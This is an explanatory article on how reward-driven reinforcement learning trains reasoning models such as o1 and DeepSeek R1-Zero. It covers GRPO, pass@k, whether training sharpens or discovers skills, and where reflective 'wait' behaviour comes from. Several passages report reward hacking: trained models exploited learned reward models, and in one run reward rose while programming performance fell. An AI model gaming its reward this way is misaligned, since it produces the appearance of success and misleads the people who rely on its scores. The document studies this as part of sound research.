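# Reward-driven self-exploration in reasoning models: where the reasoning skill comes from and how far it generalises

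## What is reward-driven self-exploration, and what would make a reasoning skill intrinsic?

Reward-driven self-exploration trains a language model by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each attempt's answer, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In its pure form, the method gives the model no worked solutions. The best-known models that had this kind of training are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

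Such models do much better at mathematics and programming than the models they started from. Researchers disagree about whether the training built a new skill or made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. In either case, the skill may not hold up on problems unlike the ones in training.

A small example makes the vocabulary of this dispute easier to follow. It comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? The human-written solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6.

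### Learning from text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, developers start with random parameters and adjust them over trillions of tokens of text so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next. In symbols, pretraining maximises the average of log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where π is the model's probability for token xₜ given the tokens before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token has the same weight in that average, whether it comes from a textbook or a muddled forum post.

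A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained any further. It continues text. Given the cookie problem, it may write a correct solution, a solution with a mistake in it, or another word problem, as if continuing a worksheet.

The text a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. For the cookie problem, this would be the three lines of arithmetic, or something longer and messier. Writing it helps the model answer correctly. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only final answers, it scored 5.2% on GSM8K, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the solution out first.

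The obvious way to get better solutions from a base model is to show it examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect pairs of prompts and good responses, here the cookie problem and its human solution, and train the model to give each token of the response a higher probability. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. Its terms come from the study of agents that act in an environment, and they apply to language models with little change. The policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y to a prompt x. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from that distribution during training. The reward is a number assigned to the rollout. A verifiable reward is one that a rule can compute, such as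 by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a program against tests. A rollout on the cookie problem gets a reward of 1 if it ends in 6 and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

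Training maximises the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over rollouts drawn from the policy. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x). Each update therefore samples some attempts and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Wang and colleagues show that SFT fits the same formula, with the weight fixed at 1 and the text supplied by a person. In RLVR, the model writes the text and the checker sets the weight.

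The checker tests only the final answer, though. If a rollout on the cookie problem adds the first two numbers it finds, 4 + 2, and outputs 6, it earns the same reward as the correct derivation. Cobbe and colleagues had already warned of solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and rewarding only the final answer will reinforce them along with the sound ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, hypothesises that human examples cap the performance of a model trained to copy them, and that free exploration might find better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways". For R1-Zero, the researchers therefore left out SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which uses the word "self-exploration", adds that people's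 written solutions often omit reflection and checking. None of the three lines in the cookie solution, for example, checks that 16 × 6 is 96, and a model that imitates such solutions gets no chance to learn to check.

The hypothesis makes one claim about imitation and another about exploration, and the first could be true while the second is false. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) raises the concern that exploration is also limited, because a model that never samples a correct solution gets no reward signal to learn from. For example, a base model that never reached the answer 6 would learn nothing from the cookie problem, however long it practised.

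Once a model has found good solutions by exploration, developers can collect its outputs and train another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate them. This is called distillation. A small model might learn the cookie problem from R1's chain of thought, including the check, without any rollouts of its own. Distillation is SFT on examples generated by a model, so a distilled model's ability to reason at length is not evidence of what exploration does.

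### Forerunners

Reward-driven self-exploration is older than reasoning models. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It knew only the rules, began with random moves, and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, and during training it independently discovered the twelve chess openings most popular among human players. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied a similar loop to language models. They prompted a 6-billion-parameter model with a few worked examples, had it write reasoning for thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process.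 They described this as an approximation to reinforcement learning. They found that the loop stalls when the model can solve no new problems, so they gave the model the answer to each failed problem, asked for reasoning that leads there, and deleted the hint before training on the result.

The comparison with AlphaZero is less exact. AlphaZero started from random parameters, so everything it learned about chess beyond the rules came from its own games. DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Nature* supplement, these included a great deal of mathematics and code, and hence a lot of written reasoning.

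### Counting attempts

How able a model looks depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct; pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that gets the cookie problem right 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, which means it has about a 92% chance of getting the problem right at least once in 256 attempts. The same model can therefore appear almost unable to solve the problem or very likely to solve it, depending on which measure is used.

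Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a single attempt by their model Codex passed the tests on three short programming tasks with probability p = 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, 100 attempts would almost certainly solve the second task and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples (n ≥ k), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 200 samples and k = 100, for example, the naive formula gives 63% and the unbiased one 75%.

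Models with the same average pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. If a model with an average pass@1 of 1% has a 1% chance on every problem, its pass@256 is about 92%. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its pass@256 is still 1%. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k therefore reflects how a model's successes are spread across problems, and much of the argument over reinforcement learning depends on this gap.

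Coverage is the set of problems a model can solve within a large, stated number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as the share of problems that at least one sample solves, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats it as the model's "reasoning boundary". This boundary is not sharp, because coverage depends on the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, Brown and colleagues raised one model's coverage from 15.9% with a single sample to 56% with 250, and across their tasks coverage kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. Coverage also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best for pass@1 and 0.8 best for pass@100. Where answers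 are short, some of the coverage is luck, since a model guessing small whole numbers at random would soon produce a correct answer such as 6.

Theorists use "coverage" differently. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the probability that a base model places on high-quality responses, which is closer to pass@1.

### Three senses of "intrinsic"

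Calling a reasoning skill intrinsic to a model can mean that the skill was already in the base model (origin), that the model follows a procedure rather than merely recalling patterns from similar problems (possession), or that the skill works outside the distribution of problems the model trained on (scope). These senses are unrelated to "intrinsic rewards", the reinforcement learning term for curiosity bonuses that an agent earns by reaching states that are new to it. They are also unrelated to rewards computed from a model's own certainty or from agreement among its answers, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the substitutes for an outside checker.

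Discussions of where a reasoning skill comes from mostly use two terms, sharpening and discovery. Sharpening means raising the probability of correct responses that the model already gave fairly often. Discovery means making correct responses likely when the model almost never produced them before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is stricter, limiting discovery to patterns that the base model would not generate even through repeated sampling. But a language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability, even if tiny, so "would not generate" has to mean "did not generate in a given number of attempts".

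Sharpening originally had a narrower meaning. Huang and colleagues used it for training that, without outside feedback, tilts a model towards the responses it is already most certain of. Such training creates no new information and only makes "hidden knowledge" easier to get at. Their mathematics is still useful when the reward comes from a checker. If training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the base model, in the ideal case each response ends up with a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose that factor is 1,000 for a correct response and 1 for a wrong one. A base model that is right 1% of the time ends up right about 91% of the time, which is sharpening. One that is right once in a million attempts ends up right about 0.1% of the time. A second round that measured the penalty from this new starting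 point would raise that to about 50%, and DeepSeek did renew its reference point every 400 training steps. Repeated sharpening could therefore, in principle, add up to discovery. However, the calculation assumes that training finds the one-in-a-million response in the first place, and a few dozen rollouts almost certainly would not.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) separates sharpening from discovery in another way. It compares short runs of tokens in each new rollout with those in earlier ones. Runs that appeared in earlier correct rollouts count as sharpening, and runs that have never appeared before count as discovery. This takes little compute during training, but it measures wording, so both a familiar argument in new words and new nonsense would count as discovery.

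A correct answer of 6 is weak evidence that a model can solve the cookie problem, because the problem and its solution have been public since 2021 and may be in the training data. This overlap between test and training material is called contamination, and it affects any test that draws on public material. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 programming problems by hand to avoid it, after noticing that more than ten public code repositories held solutions to problems from one popular competition site. A simple check is to change the numbers. With five batches of three dozen cookies and 20 people, the correct answer is 9, and a model that still gives 6 has recalled the old answer. A model that gives 9 may be following the procedure, or it may have seen enough similar problems to fill in a template. Distinguishing between the two requires more elaborate changes to the problem.

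A problem is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training problems in some respect, such as length, structure or subject. That respect should be stated, because almost any new problem differs in some way. A cookie problem with twelve steps tests whether a skill extends to longer problems, while a chemistry question that needs the same chain of unit conversions tests whether it extends to another subject. The stage of training should also be stated, since a chemistry question may be very different from the problems used in reinforcement learning and still resemble thousands of pages in the base model's pretraining data.

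A skill learned entirely through self-exploration can easily be narrow. AlphaZero learned to play without any human games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of chess, shogi and Go. A language model might be the reverse case, with a skill that came entirely from pretraining and works on nearly any subject.

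## How does trial and error against a reward train a reasoning model?

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It reports o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking before each answer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, solved 12%. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

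The post shows that more training helped, but leaves out nearly everything another laboratory would need to repeat the work, including the algorithm, the reward, the training problems and the model size. OpenAI also chose to show users a summary of each chain of thought instead of the original, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring unedited reasoning. DeepSeek published much more about R1-Zero in 2025, so most of what is publicly known about this kind of training at scale starts from that run.

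### The R1-Zero run

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The researchers put every training question into the same short template, which describes a user asking a question and an assistant reasoning and then answering, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they deliberately limited the template to this structure to see what kind of reasoning would develop without instructions about content. The template has no instruction to check the work or to write a long answer.

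At each training step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A program gave every rollout two equally weighted rewards: an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside its tags. The training algorithm then updated the model's parameters.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists DeepSeek's pool of reasoning questions in its supplement: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions are multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

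The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised the final figure to 86.7%. DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it doubled the cap and both accuracy and average length jumped. Some of the late improvement therefore came from a change the researchers made by hand, although the model had to be able to use the extra tokens. Words such as "wait" also became more common during the run. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which would cost roughly $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, excluding the cost of pretraining the base model.

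### The GRPO objective

The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a problem x, it samples a group of G rollouts y₁ … y_G from π_old, the policy as it stood when sampling began. It then adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢ ) ].

E stands for the average over problems and groups. The other symbols are easiest to take one at a time.

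Aᵢ is the advantage, which measures how much better rollout i did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts on a problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. If 14 of the 16 were correct, each correct rollout would get +0.38 and each wrong one −2.65. GRPO gives more weight to each rollout with the rarer outcome. A format reward that all 16 rollouts earn makes no difference, because it disappears when the mean is subtracted.

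The ratio ρᵢ = π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) compares the rollout's probability under the current parameters with its probability when it was sampled. The ratio is needed because DeepSeek made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 rollouts, so by the last update the policy had changed from the one that generated them. The clip function limits how much a single batch can change the policy. With ε = 0.2, a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than when it was sampled, and a failed one stops once it is 20% less likely. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which hardly limits the change. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one risks instability.

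Dᵢ estimates how far the policy π_θ has drifted from a reference policy π_ref, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It equals u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(yᵢ | x) / π_θ(yᵢ | x), and is zero when both policies give yᵢ the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave this term a weight β of only 0.001 and updated the reference policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from the base model over the run. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

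GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. This is hard for long reasoning, because a later passage may overturn an earlier one. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average score as its baseline. The two algorithms also treat length differently. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses are penalized more, which may keep responses from growing, according to the *Nature* supplement. On a mathematics test with a 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found PPO considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting and nearly as good after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and tuning, and there is little evidence that it teaches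 a model anything PPO cannot.

The reward does not identify which part of a rollout was good. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the same advantage applies to every token in a response. If a correct rollout on the cookie problem multiplies 4 by 2 and gets 6, then corrects it to 8, the mistake is reinforced as strongly as the correction. Training can distinguish them only by comparing many rollouts, some of which must succeed. A mistake that appears more often in failures than in successes becomes less likely on balance, and a habit of checking becomes more likely if rollouts that check are right more often.

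### When every attempt fails

If all 16 rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about the problem from that group, however close some attempts came. The same happens when all 16 are right, but there is less left to learn. R1-Zero's format reward is a minor exception, since the model can still learn where to put its tags from a group of wrong answers. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the KL term stays active when all the advantages are zero, and can cause the policy to drift, or even to unlearn things, on hard problems.

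Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, it is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

which is highest at p = ½ and close to Gp when p is very small. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups are wasted. On average it takes 1,000 rollouts, or about 63 groups, to see one success, and R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times. Most questions of that difficulty would never have produced a reward. At one success in a million tries, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct answer.

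The central limit on exploration is that the update can only reweight what the model has already sampled. This limit affects ordinary training sets as well as extreme cases. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a widely used set of 17,000 mathematics problems. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model produced at least one correct answer for fewer than half of them.

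The limit can change during training, however, because p depends on the current policy, not the base model. If practice on easier problems makes a hard one solvable once in 50 tries, the model starts to earn reward on it. Curriculum training orders problems by difficulty in the hope of producing this effect. Qu and colleagues tested a simpler version by mixing 256 easy problems with 256 that the model had almost never solved. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but progress then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attributed this to "ray interference", a tendency for updates to keep improving what already earns reward at the expense of everything else. In a two-problem experiment, adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one.

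These experiments used one small model, and transfer may work better in larger ones. R1-Zero's results don't show whether it does. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90%, but because it could already solve about 55% of those problems, it had plenty of signal to learn from at the start.

### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

When rewards are sparse, one option is to train a second model to score the reasoning, so that a promising failure earns more than a hopeless one. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for R1-Zero because it had found that, in large-scale reinforcement learning, the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more compute and complicates the process. In one run described in the *Nature* supplement,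 which used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A rule that compares final answers can also reward bad reasoning, as the cookie problem showed, but persuasive reasoning cannot raise the score of a wrong answer.

DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which rewards individual reasoning steps. The researchers found it difficult to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to decide whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling could not be scaled up. Because the scores again came from a learned model, they were also open to reward hacking. The researchers found the process reward model useful for choosing among finished responses, but not worth the extra computation during training.

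DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method used by game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which explores a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the branches that look best. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into tagged parts, searched over them using a second network that estimated how promising each part was, and trained the model and this network on the results. A typical chess position allows a few dozen moves, but each token of text can be any in the model's vocabulary, so DeepSeek capped how far each branch could expand, and the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The network guiding the search was also hard to train, and without a good one, repeated rounds of search and training did not improve the model.

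According to the supplement, these failures do not show that the methods cannot work. Researchers have kept trying them. *VeriGate*, for example, returns to step-level supervision for GRPO but uses the answer checker to control when that supervision applies.

In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter base model and a 16-billion-parameter one made no meaningful progress on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved. DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates, and it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version, so size cannot be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and a small model can do so if its pretraining concentrated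 on the right subject.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data. Neither reward depended on which language the model used, so nothing in the training discouraged switching. The model was also weak at tasks unlike those it had practised, such as following detailed instructions.

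For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. People and a language model then rewrote them in a conversational style, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language.
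3. A second round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning responses, mostly correct solutions sampled from the model of the previous stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness came in only for the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

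*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, the Codeforces rating measures skill at contest programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 46.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 71.7 |
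| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 72.0 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 78.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 83.3 |

Imitating a few thousand examples in stage 1 raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%, most of the way to R1-Zero's. This fits the view that the base model already had much of the ability and needed little training to use it. But the examples came from R1-Zero, so the gain from imitation also depended on R1-Zero's earlier exploration.

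The extra stages improved R1 over R1-Zero mostly in programming and in following instructions. In mathematics and science, R1 beats R1-Zero by two points on AIME but scores lower on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it got 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but it slightly lowered programming scores.

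R1 is therefore weaker evidence than R1-Zero about what self-exploration produces. Its chains of thought use "I" more often and read like a person thinking aloud because DeepSeek rewrote the cold-start examples in that style. DeepSeek warns in the *Nature* supplement that these vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". It has continued to combine SFT with reinforcement learning since. For its V4 series, released in 2026, it trained separate experts for different domains with SFT and GRPO, then distilled them into one model.

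### Widening exploration

Other researchers had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* reports that plain GRPO, applied to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47% from the same model. One cause was a collapse in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. As entropy fell, the 16 rollouts in some groups became almost identical, so they explored little more than a single attempt would.

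Clipping contributes to this by letting likely tokens become near-certain while unlikely ones can hardly grow. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops its gradient, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. It also discarded groups in which all rollouts were right or all were wrong, and sampled further questions until the batch was full. With these and some changes to the handling of long responses, the score rose from 30% to 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. Replacing the uninformative groups was the last change added and brought the biggest single gain, from 42% to 50%, while looser clipping added two points. But discarding groups only saves compute, and problems that the model never solves drop out of training.

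An entropy bonus counters the collapse directly by adding a term to the objective that rewards spread-out probabilities. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) lists several variants, including bonuses for novel responses, and traces them to older work on curiosity in reinforcement learning. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) learns which steering word to favor at the start of a sentence, but only where the model is very uncertain how to go on.

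It is doubtful whether more randomness helps with problems the model has never solved. Qu and colleagues collected problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times out of 128. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus did no better, and the model's entropy grew out of control. Looser clipping also raised entropy without solving noticeably more problems. Training directly for pass@k, which is meant to encourage variety, did worse. This does not contradict the *DAPO* result, which was an average over problems that the model could often solve by the end. If a proof needs an unusual idea followed by forty correct steps, making every token a little more random makes the model slightly more likely to find the idea but much less likely to get all forty steps right.

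Information from outside did help. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human-written solution and had it continue from there, using the shortest opening from which it had succeeded at least once. Half of the hard training prompts came with such an opening and half without. After training, the model solved about 10% more of the hard problems unaided than with standard training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. They attribute this to the model restating and revisiting the given opening, which teaches it to succeed from positions it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It then did better on problems with an opening and worse on those without, as the explanation predicts.

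Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints for problems on which every rollout failed. The hint writer sees the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution. The danger is that a hint does the work itself. "Try factoring the left-hand side" leaves the reasoning to the model, but writing out the factors does not. To measure this they define hint reliance, ρ_c, as the average over correct rollouts of log π(y | x, hint) − log π(y | x), and they prove that

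p ≥ p_hint · exp(−ρ_c),

where p_hint and p are the success rates with and without the hint. If hinted attempts succeed half the time and ρ_c is 2, unaided attempts must succeed at least 6.8% of the time. The hint writer earns more for hints that produce a mixture of right and wrong answers with low reliance. In practice Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the rollout, so the theorem motivates the reward but does not guarantee its effect. On six mathematics tests, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose to 44.2%, compared with 41.1% for plain GRPO. Each step took 2.6 times as long, however, and since both methods ran for 500 steps, it is unclear how far plain GRPO would have got in the same time.

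Much vaguer help can also be enough. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) add the name of a technique, such as "Generating functions", to about half of the rollouts on each problem. A small commercial model suggests two techniques per problem, and nobody checks whether they are useful. An extra training term transfers what the model learns to prompts without the suggestion. With 8 rollouts per problem, the method averaged 48.9% pass@1 on five mathematics tests. Plain GRPO averaged 45.4% with 8 rollouts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. Lee and colleagues list only one random seed, so the lead over 32 rollouts means little, but the method matched that result with about a third of the training compute. Choosing suggestions at random worked better than choosing those that had helped most on each problem, so the benefit seems to have come more from variety than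 from good advice.

None of the three kinds of guidance is pure self-exploration, because the openings come from people, the hints draw on reference solutions, and the names of techniques come from another model. If a problem becomes solvable with this help, that shows the model could learn the solution, but not that the model would have found it alone.

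## Where do reflection, checking and long reasoning come from?

R1-Zero's template did not include an instruction to check its work, and no reward was specifically for checking, yet by the end of the run the model often did it. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning had produced the habit. Its evidence is a count of certain words, steady growth in response length and one transcript.

### DeepSeek's evidence

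*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the number of words signalling reflection in R1-Zero's responses rose five- to seven-fold over the training run. Three people listed such words and merged their lists to get the ten that were counted: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek infers that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

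The transcript, printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for the researchers as well as the model.

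DeepSeek's excerpt shows that the model could interrupt itself, but not that the interruption helped. The equation the model had reached before the pause was correct. It factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a) = 0, which leaves one valid solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. After the pause, the model repeats the squaring it had already done, and the excerpt ends before any answer.

DeepSeek's counts of reflective words are totals, not adjusted for length, and R1-Zero's responses grew much longer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same 500 MATH problems to R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206, an increase of about eightfold in both cases. If the responses in DeepSeek's count grew as much, each one contained more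 reflective words than before, but those words made up a slightly smaller share of the text. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different responses, but words like "but" and "however" become more numerous in any text that gets longer.

Longer responses alone can't explain the rise of "wait", which the model almost never used at first. But its use spiked at almost the same time as DeepSeek doubled the length limit, at step 8,200. A rollout that hits the limit has no final answer and gets no accuracy reward, so the old limit discouraged long re-examination, and raising it removed that pressure. The model had occasionally used "wait" since step 4,000, so the new limit did not create the habit, but it may account for much of the spike. *DeepSeek-R1* nonetheless describes the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

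### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also looked for reflection in several base models, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They sampled eight responses to each of the 500 problems, at ten temperatures, and searched for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again". Such phrases don't always indicate reflection (one response included "increase *k* and check again", which only describes a loop), so the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each response.

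Nearly all the base models reflected at least sometimes, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it generated the stage direction "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then a correct formula. The stage direction resembles internet forum writing, which is probably where the model learned the pattern.

Reflection was therefore present before reinforcement learning, which made it more common in R1-Zero than in its base model. This fits the view that training sharpens existing skills better than the view that it discovers new ones, at least for the act of stopping to reconsider. However, the test was generous because it counted a problem as showing reflection if just one of eight responses did. A base model that occasionally writes "wait" may still be far from able to find its own mistakes over thousands of tokens.

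### A bias towards long wrong answers

Longer responses may also be partly an accident of the algorithm. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed, each rollout contributes to the objective an average over its tokens,

(1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ),

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its token t. Each token therefore carries a weight of Aᵢ/|yᵢ|.

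In the earlier group with 2 correct rollouts out of 16, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.38. Each token therefore has a weight of −0.0038 in a wrong rollout of 100 tokens, but only −0.00038 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training discourages the tokens of the longer rollout a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. It also reinforces each token of a correct rollout more strongly when the rollout is short, which favours short correct answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with PPO therefore often had the bias too.

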